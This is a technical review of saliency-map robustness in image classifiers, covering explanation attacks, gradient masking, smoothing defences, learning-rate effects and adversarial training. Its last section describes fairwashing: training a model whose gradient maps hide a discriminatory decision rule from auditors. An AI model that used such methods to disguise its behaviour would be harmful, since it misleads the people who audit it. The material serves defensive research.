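### The attacker gets the same derivative

Training a network through the threshold requires a substitute, D, for the missing derivative ∂h/∂g. The developer multiplies D by ∂g/∂θ, the effect of the weights on the raw map. An attacker can multiply the same D by ∂g/∂x, the effect of the image on the raw map, computed from a softplus copy of the network. Any D accurate enough for training therefore also shows the attacker how to change the image.

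To train with Levine and colleagues' loss, the developer has to run the attack, because the penalty compares x with the worst perturbed input x̃ that the developer can find. If the threshold makes this search fail, the network trains against harmless perturbations. If the search succeeds, an attacker with the same model can run it too.

Keeping the differentiable stand-in for the threshold secret wouldn't help much, because the standard ones are public. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, advises evaluators to replace a non-differentiable layer with a differentiable version or use the approximate backward pass introduced by Athalye and colleagues. A threshold therefore protects a map only against attackers who try neither of these methods nor a gradient-free search.

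The attacker can also use a worse approximation than the developer, because the attack only has to succeed on one image, while the developer's errors go into the weights and affect the maps of all images.

Keeping the map differentiable makes a defence easier to test. Chen and colleagues relied on gradient attacks to test R2ET because they considered such attacks stronger than black-box ones when there is no sign of obfuscated gradients.

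## Does a stable map mean a more robust model?

Sparsifying and clipping change the saliency maps after the classifier has computed its gradients, and they leave its weights unchanged. The maps become more stable, but the classifier makes the same predictions and is vulnerable to the same attacks on those predictions. The same is true of Sparse MoreauGrad.

A model can have a perfectly stable saliency map and still change its prediction under a tiny perturbation. Consider a linear classifier that labels a photograph "dog" whenever a weighted sum of its 150,528 pixel values is positive. Its gradient map is its list of weights, which is the same for every image, so the top-K overlap is 100% under any perturbation. If the weights average 0.01 in size and a photograph scores 5, moving every pixel value by one brightness level (1/255) against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 5.9. The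 score becomes negative and the label changes, although a person wouldn't notice the difference in the photograph.

The reverse also happens. Suppose a class score depends on two pixels, A and B:

S = x_A + 0.001 · sin(2π · x_B / 0.001)

Pixel B barely matters to the prediction, because changing it never moves the score by more than 0.002. But the score oscillates so quickly as B changes that its slope with respect to B swings between −6.3 and 6.3, while its slope with respect to A is always 1. Moving B by 0.00025, less than a tenth of a brightness level, can take B's slope from 6.3 to 0 and make A the top-ranked pixel in the map, without changing how robust the prediction is.

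### Does a steadied map hide a fragile network?

Ghorbani and colleagues regard a changed map as an accurate reflection of a fragile network, and they illustrate this with a drawing of a two-input classifier. The classifier's lines of equal loss are made of many nearly straight pieces that meet at corners, and the gradient is perpendicular to these lines. Near a corner, a small push is enough to move an image from a piece where the gradient points sideways to one where it points upwards, which swaps the importance of the two inputs in the map. The corner is a property of the network, so a critic could object that steadying the map hides a defect that users should know about.

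The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a single raw map doesn't reveal the defect either. It shows the slopes at one image, and a user would have to compute maps for several nearby images to see that the slopes change. Sparsified SmoothGrad computes such maps, and its vote shares show how much the maps agree.

Thresholding and ordinary rescaling both discard the length of the gradient, which affects how easily a prediction changes. If the winning class leads by 2 and the gradient of that lead has length 1, the label flips at a distance of roughly 2 from the input. If the gradient has length 20, the label flips at roughly 0.1. An engineer can compute the gradient's length separately.

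A defender of smoothing can also reply that a SmoothGrad map accurately shows how the score changes on average near the image, because it is the gradient of the averaged score. In the two-pixel example, noise with σ = 0.1 covers hundreds of ripples, whose slopes cancel. SmoothGrad therefore gives A a score of 1 and B a score of about 0, which is what most users would want to know. A radiologist deciding where to take a biopsy doesn't need to know about a slope that reverses within a tenth of a brightness level.

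That reply works less well for Sparsified SmoothGrad, which drops the sign of each derivative before averaging. If the map keeps one pixel per copy, it keeps B whenever B's slope is steeper than 1 in either direction, which happens in 90% of the copies. The finished map scores B at 0.90 and A at 0.10. It is stable and correctly shows which pixel usually has the steeper slope, but it ranks an irrelevant pixel first.

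Averaging can also mislead when a prediction attack has altered the image. Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a photograph of a cat "guacamole", but adding noise usually restores the label "cat". In Levine and colleagues' map, each noisy copy contributes the gradient of its own highest-scoring class. The user then sees the label "guacamole" beside a map that mostly explains "cat".

The software could reveal this by showing what share of the noisy copies got the displayed label. This would take little extra computation, because the network already classifies each copy to compute its gradient. Cohen and colleagues build their certified classifier from such a vote. Using the vote as the prediction would make the classifier more robust but somewhat less accurate, and the map and the label would then describe the same neighbourhood.

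Ghorbani and colleagues suggested defending the network itself, either by training it to limit its non-linearity or by converting pixel values into coarse codes such as thermometer encoding, which represents each value by a row of zeros and ones. Thermometer encoding was one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues later broke by working around masked gradients. Limiting the non-linearity has held up better.

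### The MNIST experiments

If fragile maps come from fragile networks, training a network to resist prediction attacks might also make its maps more stable. Levine and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits, using a small network with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers. They trained one copy normally and another on digits altered by L2 prediction attacks, using another team's published training code with its default settings. Then they ran their explanation attack on the gradient maps of both.

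The attack could change a digit by an L2 distance of 10 standard deviations of pixel intensity. That is about 3.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, equivalent to changing all 784 pixels by 28 brightness levels each. K was again a quarter of the pixels, so chance would give an overlap of about 25%. The robustly trained network kept 58.5% of its top pixels and the ordinary one 57.3%. With 10,000 test digits, the 1.2-point difference between these two networks is probably real. But two ordinary networks trained from different random starting points might differ by as much, and Levine and colleagues reasonably treat it as no improvement.

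They then trained the same kind of network with their penalty on map changes, rerunning the attack against the current weights for every batch of 512 digits. After 30 passes through 48,000 digits, the overlap under the same attack was above 80%. Accuracy on unattacked digits fell only slightly, even with a very large penalty, and their maps looked cleaner.

The experiment used one small network on the easiest of the standard image sets, and tested it with the attack it had trained against. Levine and colleagues also describe no prediction attack on the network with the steadier maps, so the experiment doesn't show whether its predictions became more robust. There is little reason to expect much improvement, because the penalty is smallest when the map doesn't change at all around each digit, and the linear classifier above already meets that condition.

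Later work mostly contradicts the finding that robust training leaves maps as fragile as before. Mehrpanah and colleagues score map change on a scale from 0 to 2. Adversarial training reduced this score from 0.61 to 0.21 for a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, from 0.35 to 0.18 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.27 to 0.18 for a ResNet-34 on STL-10, another small photograph set.

The size of the attacks may explain the disagreement. Mehrpanah and colleagues allowed an L2 perturbation of 1 standard deviation, spread over the 150,528 values of an Imagenette photograph. Levine and colleagues allowed 10, spread over the 784 values of an MNIST image, which is about 140 times as large per value. Robust training could plausibly smooth the network close to each image without helping much against perturbations as large as those in the MNIST attack.

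### Curvature, and smoothing only the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues made precise how curvature links a network to the fragility of its saliency maps. The images near x that get exactly the same class score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An explanation attack that holds the score constant moves the image along this surface, and the map changes because the perpendicular turns. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 turns the perpendicular by about 6 degrees. On a circle of radius 0.01, the same step goes around more than once.

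For a network with softplus units, they prove that

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(x, x′) ≤ β · C · d(x, x′)

Here h is the gradient map scaled to length 1, λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, and d is the distance between the two images measured along the surface. C depends on the weights, and β sets how sharply the softplus units bend. If the surface is crumpled, the distance along it can be much longer than the straight-line distance, so two images that look identical may be far apart along it and have very different maps.

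In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee. Softplus rounds off the kinks, and a smaller β makes them gentler, so the bound shrinks in proportion to β. The bound explains the direction of the effect but is too large to certify a map, because C involves the product of the norms of all the weight matrices. For 16 layers with weight matrices of norm 10, that product would be 10¹⁶.

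This led Dombrowski and colleagues to β-smoothing. The user keeps the ReLU network for predictions but computes the map from a copy that uses softplus instead of ReLU, with β set to about 1. When they lowered β on an attacked image, the original map reappeared for all six explanation methods they tested. β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy.

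Averaging gradients over noise is closely related to replacing ReLU with softplus. For a single ReLU unit with weights w, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging the gradient over a particular bell-shaped noise distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus unit. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.74/(β · ‖w‖). With β = 1 and ‖w‖ = 10, that is 0.17, which is within the range Smilkov and colleagues recommended for SmoothGrad. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, although the two methods produce similar-looking maps there too.

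They also attacked the smoothed maps directly, with 100 targeted attacks per method. The β-smoothed maps ended up further from the attacker's target than unsmoothed ones and did about as well as SmoothGrad. This is better evidence than a failed attack on a thresholded map, because softplus gives the attacker a complete gradient. But most of the searches against β-smoothed maps ran for 500 steps or fewer, compared with 1,500 for most of the unsmoothed maps. The attacks on β-smoothed maps still changed the images at least as much as the attacks on unsmoothed maps did.

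Dombrowski and colleagues stress that β-smoothing leaves the model unchanged, so, like thresholding, it does nothing about prediction attacks. The map may also describe a different network from the one making the predictions, because smoothing replaces ReLU units with softplus units. A ReLU unit outputs 0 when its input is 0, while a softplus unit outputs 0.69/β, so with β = 1 every layer passes on values that later layers never received in training. When Mehrpanah and colleagues swapped softplus units into a trained ResNet-50, accuracy on the ten Imagenette classes fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance. The attack turned that network's map by 0.00, the smallest change in their comparison.

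With β-smoothing, the prediction still comes from the intact network, and only the map comes from the softplus copy. The maps that Dombrowski and colleagues show are sensible pictures of the objects, so the damage must depend on the network and on β. Running the softplus copy on labelled images would show whether it still behaves like the classifier it is supposed to explain.

### A flatter network from a larger learning rate

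Training can lower the curvature of the network itself, but penalising curvature directly requires second derivatives at every training step. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made training about four times slower. Their alternative changes only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

The argument has two links. The first concerns the loss as a function of the weights. If the loss is a parabola with curvature c, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1 and c = 30, that factor is −2, so the weights overshoot further each time and never settle. Training can only settle where the curvature is low enough, and for networks near the end of training the corresponding limit is

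total curvature with respect to the weights ≤ 2/η

A larger learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharp minima. The second link is a known inequality relating a network's sensitivity to its weights and its sensitivity to its input. The first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so a network that barely reacts to small changes in those weights can't react strongly to small changes in the image.

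Together these put an upper bound on curvature with respect to the image, and the bound falls as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that the curvature falls too, but their proof doesn't establish that. If the bound drops from 20 to 4, the curvature could still rise from 1 to 3. They also argue that the gap between the curvature and its bound shrinks at larger learning rates, which works against their conclusion. The proof also assumes a loss with smooth derivatives, which a ReLU network doesn't have. Support for the claim therefore has to come from the experiments.

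For these, they trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette and stopped each run when the training loss reached a set level, so that the networks being compared fitted the data about equally well. They attacked the maps of 500 images per network and separately measured the effect of random perturbations. These are the results for gradient maps on the ResNet-50:

| Training method | Accuracy | Map change, attack | Map change, random |
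| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Softplus units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Softplus units added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the weights to tolerate small changes to themselves. The larger learning rate matched the best of the usable methods on attacked maps, gave nearly the best accuracy and added no computation. A single large learning rate made the transformer's training unstable, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used the high rate for the body of the network and a tenth of it for the final classifying layer. Accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, and the map change fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

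The last two columns of the table give reason to doubt the attack. On the ordinary network, it changed the map more than random noise did, as an attack should. On the networks that look most stable, random noise changed the map more than the attack did. The same happened on the ordinary network for two other kinds of map. Gradient times input changed by 0.12 under attack and 0.25 under random noise, and integrated gradients changed by 0.10 and 0.20. Unless the random perturbations were larger than the attack's, the attack failed to find changes that random noise produced.

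Masked gradients would explain this, at least for the ResNets with ReLU units. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the log-probability instead of the class score, so in a ReLU network the attacker's gradient comes only from the softmax. Within one linear region of the network, the map is a weighted sum of the differences between the winning class's gradient and each other class's gradient, and only the weights can change. With two classes there is only one difference, so the map's direction is constant and the attacker's gradient is exactly zero. With ten classes the attacker has a gradient, but it contains no information about the borders between regions. The attack also ran for only ten steps of size 0.01.

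The improvement is therefore probably smaller than the drop from 0.61 to 0.10 suggests. Under random perturbations, which don't depend on a gradient, it is about a third, from 0.23 to 0.15. It also varies. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the larger learning rate lowered the attacked score from 0.35 to 0.24, while the input-gradient penalty raised it to 0.57.

There is still good reason to think this route can improve the model as well as the map. The second link in the argument limits the size of the input gradient, and with a smaller gradient an attacker has to change the image more to close the same gap between two classes. However, the comparison covers accuracy, map stability, computing time and the number of settings to tune, but not resistance to prediction attacks.

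A transformer's gradient maps and attention maps can differ in stability. Users often look at attention weights instead of gradients. These weights add up to 1 across the image patches, and Mehrpanah and colleagues show that an attacker has more room to change them when they are concentrated on fewer patches. A larger learning rate concentrates them, so it can make attention maps easier to manipulate even as it steadies the gradient maps. Adversarial training steadied the attention maps by spreading the weights almost evenly, which made the maps useless as explanations.

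### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, start from the same link with curvature. They analyse a model with a single unit, S = H(w·x), and show that its gradient map obeys

‖map(x′) − map(x)‖ ≤ (largest |H″|) · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

The bound suggests looking at curvature, but the model behind it is too simple to explain why one region of a heatmap replaces another. The model's gradient map is the weight list w multiplied by one number, H′, so changing the image brightens or dims the whole map without changing the ranking of the pixels. A user who sees normalised maps would see no change.

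Their method adds a small block to a network after its first stage. The block blurs each feature map (the grid of outputs from one filter) with a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter, recombines the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the unblurred originals. The network then goes through adversarial training with the block in place. The blurring is meant to remove fine, rapid fluctuations that would otherwise reach the gradient. Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the block on three image sets. Two of them show the pattern:

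| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Imagenette, clean accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette, accuracy under attack | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |

The stability test added Gaussian noise to an image, kept the cases where the label stayed the same, and compared the structure of the two maps. Adversarial training made the maps steadier on all the image sets, and the blurring block made them steadier still, with the largest gain on Imagenette. Yet blurring hardly changed the accuracy under attack. On Imagenette that accuracy was only a little above the 10% expected from guessing, so the network was almost defenceless against prediction attacks despite having steadier maps than its ordinary counterpart.

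The weak result on Imagenette may come from the training attack. It allowed changes of up to one brightness level but took steps of two levels, so every step overshot and each pixel value could only jump between the two ends of its allowed range. On CIFAR-10, the training limit was 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, which is three times the usual limit for that dataset. If the test attack had the same limit, 54% is surprisingly high, and the attack may have been weak.

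Bhusal and colleagues also report a trade-off in which adversarial training made maps less stable by a second measure, relative output stability. This is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the class scores, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10 it worsened from 2.33 to 2.55, and blurring lowered it only to 2.54. But steadier class scores make the ratio larger, so a network can do worse on this measure even if its map is also steadier. If an ordinary network's map changes by 20% while its scores change by 2, the ratio is 0.10. If a robust network's map changes by 15% while its scores change by 1, the ratio is 0.15. So I don't read these figures as showing that robust training harms maps.

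Neither measure uses an explanation attack, and random noise is a much weaker test. The study therefore supports the claim that robust training makes saliency maps more stable under accidental changes, but it does not show how the maps would hold up against perturbations chosen to alter them.

Its most useful result may be from a survey of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. They rated gradient maps from the three kinds of network, for images of clothes and CIFAR-10 photographs, without knowing which network produced each map. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that they trusted the classification, based on the explanation, averaged 2.02 for the ordinary network, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring added. On CIFAR-10, the networks they trusted more make about twice as many mistakes on unaltered photographs. The cleaner maps raised the students'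 trust, although they carried no information about how often the network is right.

### Stable maps of a deceptive model

The attacks discussed so far alter the image, but a developer can also alter the model, and then a stable map offers no protection. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier there is another that gives the same output on all real data but has almost any gradient map the developer chooses.

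The proof relies on the fact that real data, such as natural photographs, vary in far fewer independent ways than they have input values. Training fixes how the score changes as one real image turns into another, but not how it changes in directions that lead away from real images, so a developer can set those slopes at will. Most directions are of this kind, so they dominate the gradient map. If the data vary in d directions out of D, the average squared error between the map the developer chose and the one the user sees is at most d/D, with both maps scaled to the same small range.

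Their example is a bank that decides on loans with the score

0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient map exposes the discrimination immediately. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds the term 1000 · (0.4 · income − taxes) to the score. For every real applicant that term is zero, so every decision stays the same. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and the map seems to show a decision based on finances.

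Sparsified SmoothGrad wouldn't help. The model is linear, so every noisy copy of the input has the same gradient. If the map keeps two of the three inputs, income and taxes score exactly 1 and gender scores exactly 0, whatever the noise or the size of the perturbation. No explanation attack can change this map, but it wrongly shows that gender has no effect on the model's output.

The model has also become extremely fragile. A man with a scaled income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2 scores 0.95 and gets the loan, but if his form gives his taxes as 0.201, his score drops to −0.05 and the bank rejects him. An auditor could detect this fragility with the same test that detects altered photographs, which checks whether the labels agree when noise is added to the input. With noise of σ = 0.1, the added term swings by about 100 in either direction, so only about half of the noisy copies would get the same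 decision as the applicant.

For deep networks, nobody can write down the extra term, so Anders and colleagues train the deceptive model directly. One part of the loss keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original, and another pulls its gradient maps towards the target. Thresholding the displayed map wouldn't hinder this, because the training uses the raw gradients and doesn't need the threshold's derivative. If the developer knew that users would see maps averaged over noisy copies of an image, they could train the model to produce the target map on noisy images too.

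Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the map that points along directions in which real data vary. In the loan example, this removes the added term and leaves about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes. The calculation is easy in that example because the auditor can see that taxes are a fixed share of income. For photographs, someone first has to estimate the directions in which real images vary, and the map's reliability depends on that estimate.
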